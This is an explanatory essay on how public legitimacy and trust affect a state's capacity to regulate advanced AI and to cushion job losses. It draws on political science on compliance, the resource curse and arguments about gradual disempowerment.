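# How Public Support Affects a State's Capacity to Govern AI and Absorb Disruption

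## Legitimacy, trust and state capacity: what the terms mean

Governments that face advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to keep society running while the technology changes work, security and public information, and they have to keep the technology itself under control. How well a state does either depends on its money, staff, information and powers of enforcement. It may also depend on its public, because laws tend to need less enforcement where people accept the authority behind them. Social scientists studied that relationship long before AI, mostly under the headings of legitimacy, trust and state capacity.

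Whether public trust helps a state govern AI is hard to settle as it stands, because "trust" and "govern" each cover several different things. Suppose that two states pass identical AI laws and give their regulators identical budgets, but most people trust the government in only one of them. That state seems likely to govern AI better, since its government could simply ask for compliance where a distrusted one would have to check and punish. But a trusting public might also let its government overlook a danger that a suspicious public would have forced it to examine.

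### Belief in the right to rule

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account many social scientists still start from, called a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe that it has authority and that they ought to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of that belief: tradition (the order has been there for a long time), charisma (people have faith in the ruler) and legality (people trust the rule of law under which officials act). Weber cared about this belief because it helps explain how people act, and he thought it produced more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit.

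The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong. The legal scholar Richard Fallon, whom Abiri (2024) quotes in *Public Constitutional AI*, defines legitimacy as an active belief, "whether warranted or not", that a claim to authority deserves respect or obedience for reasons beyond self-interest.

Normative legitimacy is a government's moral right to rule. For the philosopher John Rawls, it depends on whether the state's use of coercion is justified. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, proposed a different test, under which an authority is normally justified if people act more closely in line with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A regulator of medical AI could pass Raz's test because its rulings are far more reliable than any patient's guess, even if half the country believes it is a front for the industry. Predicting whether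 people will follow its rules requires knowing what they believe about it, while deciding whether they *should* follow them requires a moral argument such as Raz's.

The political theorist David Beetham thought Weber had overlooked people's own standards for what makes power justifiable. In Beetham's view, a government is legitimate if its subjects' beliefs would justify its power, which is different from their believing it is legitimate. Applying his view means finding out what the public thinks a government must do to deserve obedience, then checking whether the government does it. This takes more work than asking a poll question, but the result is less easily distorted in countries where people misstate their views to pollsters, which political scientists call preference falsification.

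### What people support, and why

David Easton, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of political support. Specific support is approval of what the current authorities do. Diffuse support is attachment to the political system and its offices, regardless of who holds them. Writing just after the Watergate scandal, Easton (1975) asked in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. He noted that this small change in wording described a change in attitude that could be traumatic for a political system. A government that has only specific support will struggle to restrict an AI product that millions of people enjoy. Diffuse support lets it make such a decision and survive the anger.

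Trust in government is the expectation that a government will act competently and in the public's interest. Most surveys measure trust, which is an imperfect guide to legitimacy. Easton cited work on Britain by the political scientists Citrin and Elkins, who found that people's opinions of the incumbents strongly influenced their answers about political trust. A falling trust score may therefore show only that people dislike the prime minister. Research on the US Supreme Court had a similar problem. Two scholars defined diffuse support for a court as the belief that it does its job impartially and competently, but Easton pointed out that this would be specific support under another scholar's scheme.

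Legitimacy can be measured directly. Gilley scored 72 states, with 83 per cent of the world's population, in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, using data from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Those scores are too old to help much with opinion about AI, but polls on whether people trust their government to handle AI are not a substitute for them.

People also have different grounds for accepting a government. Performance legitimacy is acceptance earned by delivering results such as growth and jobs, while procedural legitimacy comes from making decisions under rules people regard as fair. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural legitimacy, which finds that people more readily accept even an unfavorable decision if the authorities explain it intelligibly and treat them with neutrality and respect. A laid-off worker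 who is refused retraining money might accept the decision on those terms, but good economic results elsewhere in the country would give her much less reason to accept it.

Either of these grounds can produce either of Easton's kinds of support. Decades of growth can build a lasting attachment to a whole system, and one fair hearing can win a minister a few months' approval. Most governments rely on a mixture of results and procedure for their acceptance. The mixture matters for AI because mass job losses would directly weaken acceptance based on jobs, but would affect acceptance based on fair rules only indirectly.

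### State capacity and its measurement

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. Much of the modern literature starts from the sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which divided state power into two kinds. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Mann's example was the Red Queen, who can have people beheaded on command if they are close at hand. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and put decisions into effect across the whole territory. A modern state can tax income at source, recall stored information about almost anyone and enforce its will nearly anywhere within the day, none of which a Roman emperor could do. Mann called the capitalist democracies despotically weak and infrastructurally strong.

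Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, base their definition of state capacity on infrastructural power and exclude despotic power, which they treat as a feature of political regimes. They also avoid judging which uses of power are legitimate, so that researchers can study how capacity and legitimacy are related without assuming the answer. They distinguish a state that cannot act from one that has chosen not to, citing Francis Fukuyama's description of the United States as a country whose government takes on a limited range of activities but makes and enforces law very effectively within it. A country without an AI statute may be unable to enforce one, or may have chosen not to pass one.

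Capacity in this sense has three parts:

- extractive capacity, the ability to raise revenue;
- coercive capacity, the ability to defend borders, keep order and enforce the law;
- administrative capacity, the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce through competent officials.

Researchers cannot observe state capacity directly, so they infer it. Many use taxation alone, often the share of national income that the state collects, because a state that taxes well must be able to reach its population, keep records, employ reliable officials and punish evasion. Researchers often use survey-based ratings to measure the quality of the bureaucracy, and indicators such as vaccination rates to measure administrative reach. Hanson and Sigman combine many such indicators. They assume that one unobserved quantity underlies them all and use a Bayesian statistical model to estimate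 it for each country and year from how the indicators move together. Their documentation for *The State Capacity Dataset* lists 21 indicators in the final model.

The resulting estimates cover 1960 to 2015. In July 2026, Our World in Data (2026), which republishes them, still gave 2015 as the final year. The Quality of Government Institute lists another index, by Colin O'Reilly and Ryan Murphy, which covers 1789 to 2021 and draws on fiscal capacity, control of territory, the rule of law and public goods. Neither series is recent enough to reflect the staff or technical expertise governments have since acquired to deal with AI.

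Brambor et al. observe in *The Lay of the Land* that few available measures of state capacity avoid data on policy outputs and outcomes. One measure they describe, by the political scientist Hillel Soifer, counts low violent crime, high vaccination rates and a large share of workers in formal employment as evidence of capacity. If people who trust their government are more likely to accept a vaccine, this measure already includes part of the effect of trust. Tax receipts have the same problem, since some of the money comes from people who pay by choice as long as the government keeps its commitments and punishes those who cheat (quasi-voluntary compliance). A correlation between trust and capacity may therefore partly reflect how researchers built the capacity score.

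### One without the other

The Soviet Union had capacity without legitimacy in its Baltic republics. Mann names it and Nazi Germany as states that tended to have high levels of both despotic and infrastructural power. It annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and ran their schools, factories and conscription for most of the next half-century, while many of the inhabitants regarded it as an occupier. Moscow proved unwilling to hold them by force on a large scale, and by September 1991 it had lost all three. Beetham wrote that same year, in a passage Abiri quotes, that a system without legitimacy needs more extensive coercion, which is costly, and can collapse very fast because it has "only one line of defense, that of force".

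Such a state may also be less capable than it looks, even while it lasts. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, where rulers had less freedom to act alone but the population participated more. He made the point in passing and did not measure mobilisation, and other differences between the three countries might explain the gap.

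Medieval European kingdoms show legitimacy without capacity. A king might hold his throne by long custom, the first of Weber's sources of legitimacy, with few subjects questioning his title. But he governed largely through magnates, clergy and towns, who supplied and controlled the means of governing. If they refused him, he had few officials of his own to carry out his orders. A government that accepts an AI company's own safety tests because it has nobody able to run them is in a similar position, however popular it may be.

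In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". They use "legitimacy" to mean the basis on which a state can justify its authority and answer for it, which is closer to the moral sense than to Weber's. "Authoritarian efficiency" is probably too generous a label. If Beetham is right about the resources coercion takes, a state that rules without its public's acceptance uses a great deal to get whatever efficiency it has.

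### Four attitudes that surveys can confuse

A nurse may like the chatbot she uses every day, want strict rules for AI in hospitals, and not trust the health ministry to handle them well. She may still follow the rules once parliament has passed them, because she thinks parliament has the right to decide. Of these attitudes, only her acceptance of the government's authority is legitimacy.

Her neighbour could differ on every point. He might dislike AI, oppose new rules because he suspects that large companies will write them, believe the ministry's experts are competent, and deny that the government has any right to tell him what to do.

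Some of the wide demand for AI regulation may come from people who fear the companies more than they trust officials, so it does not necessarily show support for the state. Similarly, people who are enthusiastic about AI may just like the products, whether or not they have confidence in how their government is handling the technology. Abiri makes a related point about social media. The platforms greatly widened access to an audience but still faced a crisis of legitimacy, as people asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Abiri concludes that a system can be useful without being authorised. His example concerns private companies, but citizens could raise the same objection to a state that governs with AI tools, even if they find the tools convenient.

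Distrust can do harm even when people accept authority. The nurse will obey the hospital rules, but she may not report a faulty system to a ministry she expects to ignore her, and regulators depend on such reports.

### Two tasks

Part of governing AI is absorbing disruption, which means maintaining public order, public services and people's incomes while AI changes work, security and public information. For example, an employment office may have to register, pay and retrain several thousand call-centre workers whose employer has replaced them with software. The office needs the workers' cooperation, and it needs other people to keep paying the taxes that fund it.

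Control over advanced AI is a state's power to inspect, restrict or stop the most capable systems and the firms that build them. For example, an inspector might order a company to suspend the training of a new model and then verify that it has done so. Engin and colleagues identified verification as the weak point in 2026, because a regulator can require a company to make its system transparent and still be unable to assess whether it is. In exercising this control, the state deals with a small number of powerful organisations, and it needs technical staff and access to the companies' systems more than the daily cooperation of millions of people.

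Mann's account gives a reason to expect a state's capacity to absorb disruption to differ from its capacity to govern AI. He judged capitalist democracies strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble, by historical standards, in relation to dominant groups. An employment office deals with individuals, while an AI inspector deals with some of the richest companies in the world. A high score for tax collection is therefore better evidence that a state can reach laid-off workers than that it can halt a training run. Public support may also help a state with one task and hinder it with the other. A government that people accept because it delivers growth can ask them for patience during a wave of redundancies, but the same people may turn against it if it stops a technology from which they expect more growth.

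## How public support can become capacity to govern

Public support adds to a government's capacity only if it changes what people do. The political scientist Margaret Levi has studied that link since *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), which examines how governments from republican Rome to modern Australia got people to pay tax. She calls compliance quasi-voluntary when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. The state can still punish people who refuse, but it has to do so much less often.

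### Why people comply

Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, explains when people will obey a rule that burdens them. In her account, a trustworthy government keeps its promises, follows fair procedures, and can and will punish free-riders, who benefit from a rule while breaking it. People who think the government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only when coerced. Those who think it is trustworthy comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too, and those who also think it is legitimate comply without that assurance.

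Levi's example of how far this can divide a population is military service in Canada during the world wars. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. They thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they expected orders in a language not all of them spoke. They also believed the constitution allowed conscription only after an invasion of Canada. They therefore had reasons both to distrust the government and to deny its right to conscript them, and the episode cannot show which mattered more.

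*Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) argues that people's trust in government depends on how they judge their leaders' motives, the competence of officials and the government's performance. Trust makes people feel obliged to obey, which leads them to comply. Fair procedure separately strengthens this sense of obligation. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (Tyler and Mentovich, 2023) counts having a say in the decision as part of fair procedure, along with neutrality and respect.

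Levi and colleagues tested part of this chain using a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. People who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. But the survey recorded only what people said they were willing to do, so, as Levi later acknowledged, it did not test the last link, from feeling obliged to comply to actually complying.

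### Cheaper enforcement

Securing compliance through threats takes a lot of resources. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, a 2009 lecture, Tyler reviewed research on deterrence and concluded that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour more than its severity. Authorities therefore need surveillance to catch offenders, who try to hide. Many people also resume the behaviour once the police leave. In one of Tyler's own studies, belief in the law's legitimacy predicted compliance better than the perceived risk of punishment. Tyler and Mentovich add that threats can weaken people's own commitment to the rules.

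*Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) arranges a tax authority's options in a pyramid, from the least intrusive at the bottom to the most coercive at the top. Taxpayers know the coercive options exist, but an authority they see as legitimate seldom needs to use them.

Suppose a law requires every employer that screens job applications with AI to test the software for bias once a year. If most employers run the test because they accept the law, inspectors can concentrate on the few that skip it. The same applies to a fund that tops up the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI and have to take worse-paid ones. If employers pay their contributions and claimants report their earnings truthfully, the fund's staff can spend their time finding people work instead of checking forms.

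In a hypothetical example, a regulator oversees 1,000 firms and can carry out 100 investigations a year. It can identify the firms that break a rule, but it must investigate a firm before punishing it. A firm gains 2 units of money by breaking the rule, and the penalty is 5 units. Most firms comply willingly, and the rest comply only when cheating is unprofitable.

With 50 unwilling firms, the regulator can pursue every one. A cheat would gain 2 and lose 5, so even the unwilling firms comply. With 300 unwilling firms, all of them cheating, the regulator reaches only one in three. The expected penalty is then 5 × 1/3, or about 1.67, which is less than the gain of 2, so firms gain by cheating. For any number of cheats *u* above 100, the expected penalty is 5 × 100/*u*, which equals the gain when *u* is 250. Above 250, the regulator can no longer deter firms that all decide to cheat, even though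 its budget and the law haven't changed.

| Unwilling firms | Chance of punishment if all cheat | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? | Investigations needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 5.00 | No | 21 |
| 250 | 40% | 2.00 | Breaks even | 101 |
| 300 | 33% | 1.67 | Yes | 121 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.50 | Yes | 401 |

Above the tipping point, a firm's choice depends heavily on what it expects other firms to do. One of the 300 will comply if it believes the other 299 will, because it would be the regulator's only target if it cheated, but it will cheat if it believes they all will. Compliance is more fragile still because, by Levi's point about free-riders, some of the 700 willing firms may comply only as long as cheats are punished. If 100 of them start cheating too, there are 400 cheats, the chance of punishment drops to one in four, and the expected penalty drops to 1.25.

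The model leaves out several factors that affect enforcement and compliance. Regulators often cannot tell who is cheating until they investigate, and automated monitoring might one day make investigations far cheaper. Some firms gain much more than others from breaking a rule. A company's willingness to comply may also depend on its customers, staff or insurers, whatever the public thinks of the government.

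For AI, the most important omission is that only a handful of firms build the most advanced systems. If there were five developers, the regulator could use its 100 investigations a year to investigate each of them 20 times. Willing compliance by more firms elsewhere in the economy would not help it control those five. It would need technical staff, access, and ministers prepared to back an inspector against a very rich company. A single violation might also do damage that no penalty could repair. Mass compliance matters much more for managing the wide use of AI, because thousands of hospitals, schools and employers have to follow the rules and nobody can watch them all.

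### Patience with temporary losses

A government sometimes needs people to put up with a loss for a while. Help for displaced workers often arrives well after the redundancy notice, and a safety rule can take away a product people like in return for protection they may never notice. Tyler argued in a 2006 article in the *Annual Review of Psychology* that authorities are more effective in times of scarcity, crisis and conflict if most people defer to them voluntarily.

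The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the older version of this argument in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He distinguished a political system's legitimacy from its effectiveness, meaning how well it does what most people and the powerful groups expect of a government. The German and Austrian republics of the late 1920s were reasonably effective, but large and powerful groups in both countries did not accept them. When governments stopped being effective in the 1930s, legitimacy sustained democracy in the countries where it was high, while Germany, Austria and Spain did not stay democratic.

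Lipset's way of judging legitimacy weakens the argument. He took wide French support for a collaborationist regime after the defeat of 1940 as conclusive proof that French democracy had ranked low in legitimacy. Because he inferred this low legitimacy from the collapse of French democracy, he cannot also use it to explain the collapse.

*The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) avoids that problem by using a measure fixed in advance. It identifies 44 periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, 27 of which ended in breakdown. Among the European countries and former British settler colonies, democracy did not break down in any country that had at least ten years of electoral democracy before the First World War. This fits Lipset's idea, since a system that has lasted has had time to win acceptance. But the surviving democracies also tended to have more developed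 economies and more active civil societies, and either advantage might have been enough for them to survive without any reserve of legitimacy.

If the reserve exists, a government could use it to suspend a popular AI tutor for a school term while inspectors investigate harm to children, and most parents would complain but wait. It could also ask redundant workers to wait three months for a retraining place. But Lipset thought that long or repeated failure would endanger even a legitimate system. Levi sees something like this in the United States and Britain, where she argues that technological disruption and policymakers' indifferent response to it have left many people feeling that the government is not providing what they need and deserve. Patience also makes sense only if the loss is temporary, which it may not be for a 58-year-old translator whose occupation has disappeared.

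### Honest reporting

Fear of punishment may stop people from breaking a rule, but it rarely makes them volunteer information. Tyler points out that the police rely on residents to report crimes and help deal with local problems, and that threats do not motivate this help. An AI regulator also needs people to volunteer information, perhaps a radiographer who notices that new software is missing tumours, or an engineer who knows that her company released a different version of a model from the one it tested. An employment office benefits if companies warn it about redundancies early, and if trainees admit that a course is not leading to jobs.

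People can withhold such information without rejecting the government's authority, like the nurse who obeys the hospital rules but expects the ministry to ignore her reports. Levi describes grandmothers in Yuendemu, an Indigenous community in central Australia, who set up a night watch to stop children from sniffing glue because the government had failed to. They did not appear to regard the state as illegitimate, but they had no confidence that it would act. Whether people report problems probably depends more on trust than on legitimacy.

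Employee reporting can help control frontier developers in a way that mass compliance cannot, because one well-placed employee may know what the regulator needs to find out. It depends on whether a few hundred specialists trust the regulator to protect them and to understand what they tell it, and a national poll would provide very little evidence of that trust.

### Policies that outlast one government

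A policy achieves less, even while it lasts, if people expect it to be repealed. A company that expects a safety-testing rule to disappear after the next election will do the minimum rather than hire a permanent testing team, and a redundant call-centre worker may not start a three-year nursing course if she expects its public funding to end. Support across parties should make repeal less likely, since an incoming government would have less to gain from it. Support for the political system as a whole, which Easton calls diffuse support, may also help people accept programmes that don't benefit them. Levi, Sacks and Tyler cite research suggesting that people are less likely to back redistribution when legitimacy is lacking.

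Denmark is an encouraging example. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became German chancellor, three of the four main Danish parties agreed on a broad settlement to deal with the Depression. According to Cornell and colleagues, the agreement signalled to people across Danish society that democratic politics was the best hope for addressing their grievances. The established parties kept their voters, and the Danish Nazis won only 1.9 per cent of the vote in the 1939 election. However, the settlement may have created as much public support as it drew on.

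Popularity does not always protect a policy. A commentary in IPS Journal describes how Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismantled Direct File, a system that let Americans file their taxes online for free. Frustration with the complex tax system is one of the few things that unite Republicans and Democrats, but tax-preparation companies had lobbied against Direct File. An AI safety rule could be just as vulnerable, because its benefits would be spread over millions of people while a few companies would gain a great deal from its repeal.

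### Does support cause good government, or follow from it?

Each of these routes assumes that support comes first, but capacity may also produce support. A state that pays benefits on time and catches cheats will probably have both high trust and high compliance, so the two would appear together across countries even if trust did nothing to raise compliance. Lipset thought that a system could earn legitimacy by being effective for generations. Levi and colleagues describe a "virtuous circle" in which legitimacy raises compliance, compliance gives the government more capacity, and better services then raise legitimacy further. A correlation between trust and capacity is little help in estimating how strong any one link in that circle is.

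Whether public support itself adds to capacity would affect how an AI ministry should spend a limited budget. If capacity depends only on good performance, the ministry should hire inspectors and benefits staff and expect trust to follow. If support has its own effect, explaining decisions and hearing objections would also add to capacity, even though neither directly detects cheating.

The pure performance account is hard to accept because people's trust does not depend only on how well they are governed. Levi reports that in developing states trust is often higher among badly served rural populations than among people who receive relatively decent services, and that expectations explain more of the difference than the quality of the services. In Lipset's view, groups in the German army and civil service rejected the Weimar Republic because its values contradicted theirs, not because it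 was ineffective. Support that varies for reasons other than performance might still make no difference to what the government can do.

Research methods add to the uncertainty. A survey-based study in Zambia found that foreign aid improved relations between citizens and the state, while field experiments in Uganda suggested the opposite. Levi notes that surveys and field experiments can produce very different findings on questions like this.

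### Hasty rules and blocked rules

Public feeling can also push a government into bad decisions. The commentary in IPS Journal argues that distrust creates demand for restrictive rules, as happened with banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and that after an accident it can lead a country to abandon a technology. It gives the example of Germany, where public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster led the government to shut down its nuclear power plants. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) describes a similar reaction to AI, citing temporary limits on connecting data centres to the grid around Dublin and proposals for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States.

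The institute calls such measures blunt, but it also urges governments to embrace AI, and blocking a data centre may be exactly what people who object to one near their homes want. The better criticism is that these measures do not address many of the worries behind them. Blocking a data centre does not show whether a model is dangerous, and it does not help someone who has already lost her job to software. The institute's proposed transition programme for workers, which governments would develop before the disruption becomes obvious, would help her more.

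The public can also block a useful rule, such as a restriction on a popular chatbot with a serious flaw. A government with diffuse support can better resist public pressure in both cases. Such pressure is therefore a strong objection to relying on popularity, but a much weaker one to the claim that legitimacy adds to capacity.

### Trust without scrutiny

Trust could make a government worse at its job if it leads people to stop checking the government's work. Tyler quotes the social psychologists Kelman and Hamilton, who found that once people let an authority decide what is right, they may stop judging the morality of its orders for themselves. Levi, Sacks and Tyler likewise warn that legitimacy means only that people accept the exercise of power, and that governments have often used that acceptance for morally dubious ends.

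Even fair procedure can be misused. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) calls it a "double-edged sword" in its subtitle. If courteous treatment makes people readier to accept a loss, a benefits office could use it to get them to accept a wrong decision. A claimant whose payments stop because of an error in an AI system might get a polite letter and a hearing, and conclude that the office must be right.

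The risk is greatest in the control of advanced AI, because so few outsiders can check what a company tells the government. If voters assume that officials have examined a new model properly, ministers have less reason to pay for the examination. One safeguard is for people to base their trust on institutions that can expose the government's false claims. Levi and colleagues argue that leaders' promises become more credible when elections can remove them and parliaments control their budgets. Independent auditors with access to AI systems could have a similar effect, as long as they were free to publish bad news.

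### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Levi considers it overwhelmingly difficult to vary people's beliefs about government and observe how they respond. Partial tests are more realistic. Researchers could measure trust in several regions before a new AI rule takes effect, ensure that every region has the same inspectors and penalties, and then count violations through random inspections. If trust produces compliance, the more trusting regions should have fewer violations. If the difference disappears among regions with equally good public services, government performance is the more likely cause.

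An employment office could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning claimants to receive faster payment, a fuller explanation of its decisions, or neither. It could then check their reported earnings against payroll records. If claimants who got only the explanation reported more honestly than those who got neither, that would be evidence that fair treatment has an effect apart from material results.

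Researchers could test whether public pressure produces bad rules by comparing laws passed within weeks of an accident with laws that officials had already been preparing. The comparison should cover countries with high and low trust and record which laws governments later had to reverse.

It is hard to judge from complaints alone whether trust reduces scrutiny, since a low number may just mean that the system works well. Random audits of an AI system for welfare payments would show how many errors it makes. If people in trusting regions challenged a smaller share of those errors than people elsewhere, some failures would be going unreported because of trust.

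There are too few frontier developers for statistical tests like these to be of much use. Researchers would instead have to study particular decisions to find out what an inspector demanded, whether the company complied, and whether ministers held firm because of public support or for some other reason.

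## Arguments that advanced AI changes the state's dependence on its public

Public support adds to a government's capacity only while the government needs something from its people, such as their taxes, their patience or their information. Several writers argue that advanced AI could remove much of that need. A government could then ignore its public with few consequences, and public support would add much less to its capacity.

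### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and each can check the other. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state an absent Leviathan if it is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect anyone's rights, and a despotic Leviathan if society is too weak to resist it. The corridor lies between the two. Countries stay in it through a continuing contest, as people push back when the state oversteps but also demand that it govern better.

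*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the balance of power between the state and society as fragile. Both sides keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can help one more than the other. Factory work, for example, once helped society. The paper cites research arguing that industrial employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and notes that democracies adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining.

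They then ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change the balance. By AGI they mean a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A government that used AGI well could come to dominate society, but if individuals and private groups adopted it faster than the government, the state could lose authority to them.

### How AI could upset the balance

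AGI could make it much easier for people to organise without the state. A group running thousands of AI agents might outcompete a traditional institution. Agents could also negotiate a settlement between a polluting factory and its neighbours, which would today require a regulator. People plotting a coup could use the same tools to organise it.

A government can regulate only what it can observe and record, a condition the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. AGI could let officials follow people's behaviour in real time, but people could also use it to build financial structures or false identities that officials cannot see through. Bullock and colleagues expect something like an arms race between these two uses. Electronic payments have already helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have created a new way to launder money.

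Enforcement would become cheaper too, and so possibly harsher, because many laws rely on officials to overlook minor breaches. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions, but a traffic officer can let them off.

Cheaper enforcement reduces a state's need for public support. The regulator in the earlier example could carry out 100 investigations a year, but needed 401 to deter cheating if none of its 1,000 firms complied willingly. If AI cut the cost of an investigation by slightly more than three-quarters, the existing budget would cover all 401. The regulator could then enforce the rule whatever firms thought of its authority, but it would still need people to report harms that its inspectors did not know to look for.

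Institutions also have to keep up with faster change. They could use AI to adjust regulations continuously or consult millions of citizens at once, but people may not trust a system they cannot inspect. Bullock and colleagues recommend Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on the social network X, as a model. It favours notes supported by users with different politics, and anyone can read its algorithm.

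Better encryption would protect people from surveillance, but it could also block police searches that are justified. Reliable proof of identity would help a benefits office tell a claimant from a deepfake, though it could also help the government track the claimant.

AI could take over decisions that government officials now make. The US tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are easy to process. Those audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI official, and agencies that share one model may all repeat its mistakes.

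A single AI system could also take over decisions that thousands of agency officials now make separately, which would give the few people who controlled it power over all those decisions. Citizens might instruct their government through "digital twins", AI models of individual voters that could answer far more policy questions than anyone has time for. An inaccurate or manipulated twin would misrepresent the voter, and even an accurate one might leave the voter with little part in politics.

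Most of these changes could push a country in either direction, so the argument does not show where any particular country will end up. A country could also move in both directions at once, if its government watched citizens closely but depended on an AI company it could not restrain.

AI may also add less to state capacity than its abilities suggest. In one field test that Bullock and colleagues describe, a model identified sham firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently.

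### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people reasonably well mainly because they cannot function without them. It suggests that the state's reliance on human work may give the public more control than voting does, though voting is more visible. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to depend on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

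AI could weaken each form of dependence. If machines do most of the work, a government gains less from having a skilled population. If AI companies earn most of the income, the government can tax their profits instead of wages. Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A government that harms the communities they come from risks a coup, or its forces may stand aside while others overthrow it. Autonomous drones have no ties to those communities, so using them in place of soldiers and police could reduce that risk.

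In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might have better services, less crime and a good income from the state, but very little influence over it. In absolute disempowerment, they could lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet their needs even in a rich economy.

Drago and Laine develop the economic side of this argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. After AI has replaced most workers, a government that no longer earned anything from an educated workforce would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers for their children.

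If this is right, a state could have plenty of money to absorb disruption but little reason to spend it on people who lost their jobs. Its control over advanced AI might also weaken. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will hesitate to shut one down, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

### The comparison with oil states

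Some countries already rely largely on income that does not come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them depend on oil. The "resource curse" is the claim that such wealth tends to harm a country's economy or politics.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed research on the political effects of natural resource wealth. He found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poorer countries. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became democratic. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy.

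Haber and Menaldo reached a different conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing countries can mislead, because lasting differences between countries might explain both their politics and their reliance on resources. When they followed individual countries over long periods, increases in resource reliance were not associated with more authoritarian government. Many of their tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

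Ross answers that other studies still find the link after allowing for fixed differences between countries. He also points out that bad government discourages companies from looking for oil, which should make oil look less harmful than it is. He thinks oil's effect on authoritarianism emerged only after the 1970s, so a study covering a much longer period might miss it. His reply makes it hard to dismiss the curse as a statistical illusion, but researchers still disagree about under what conditions it occurs.

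Living conditions can also differ widely between oil-rich states. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by an autocrat who had held power since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

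Drago and Laine suggest that changes in a country's tax receipts could be an early sign of the intelligence curse. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They would worry if AI made a country's revenue look more like that of the oil producers. But the revenue share seems to be a poor guide unless we also know who controls the money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024, while Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world.

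Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Research cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. This evidence gives more reason to expect AI to prolong existing autocracies than to expect it to make established democracies collapse.

It is uncertain whether AI income would have the same effects as oil income. Petroleum is the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy, and Ross notes that nobody has carefully tested why other resources differ. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Better surveillance and armed drones could also remove the fear of revolt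 that made some Gulf rulers generous.

AI may also give many governments less money than oil would. A state can tax oil where it comes out of the ground, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that much of AI's profit comes from intellectual property, which a multinational can hold in any country. A tax on robots would not capture that profit, though a levy on digital services could capture some of it.

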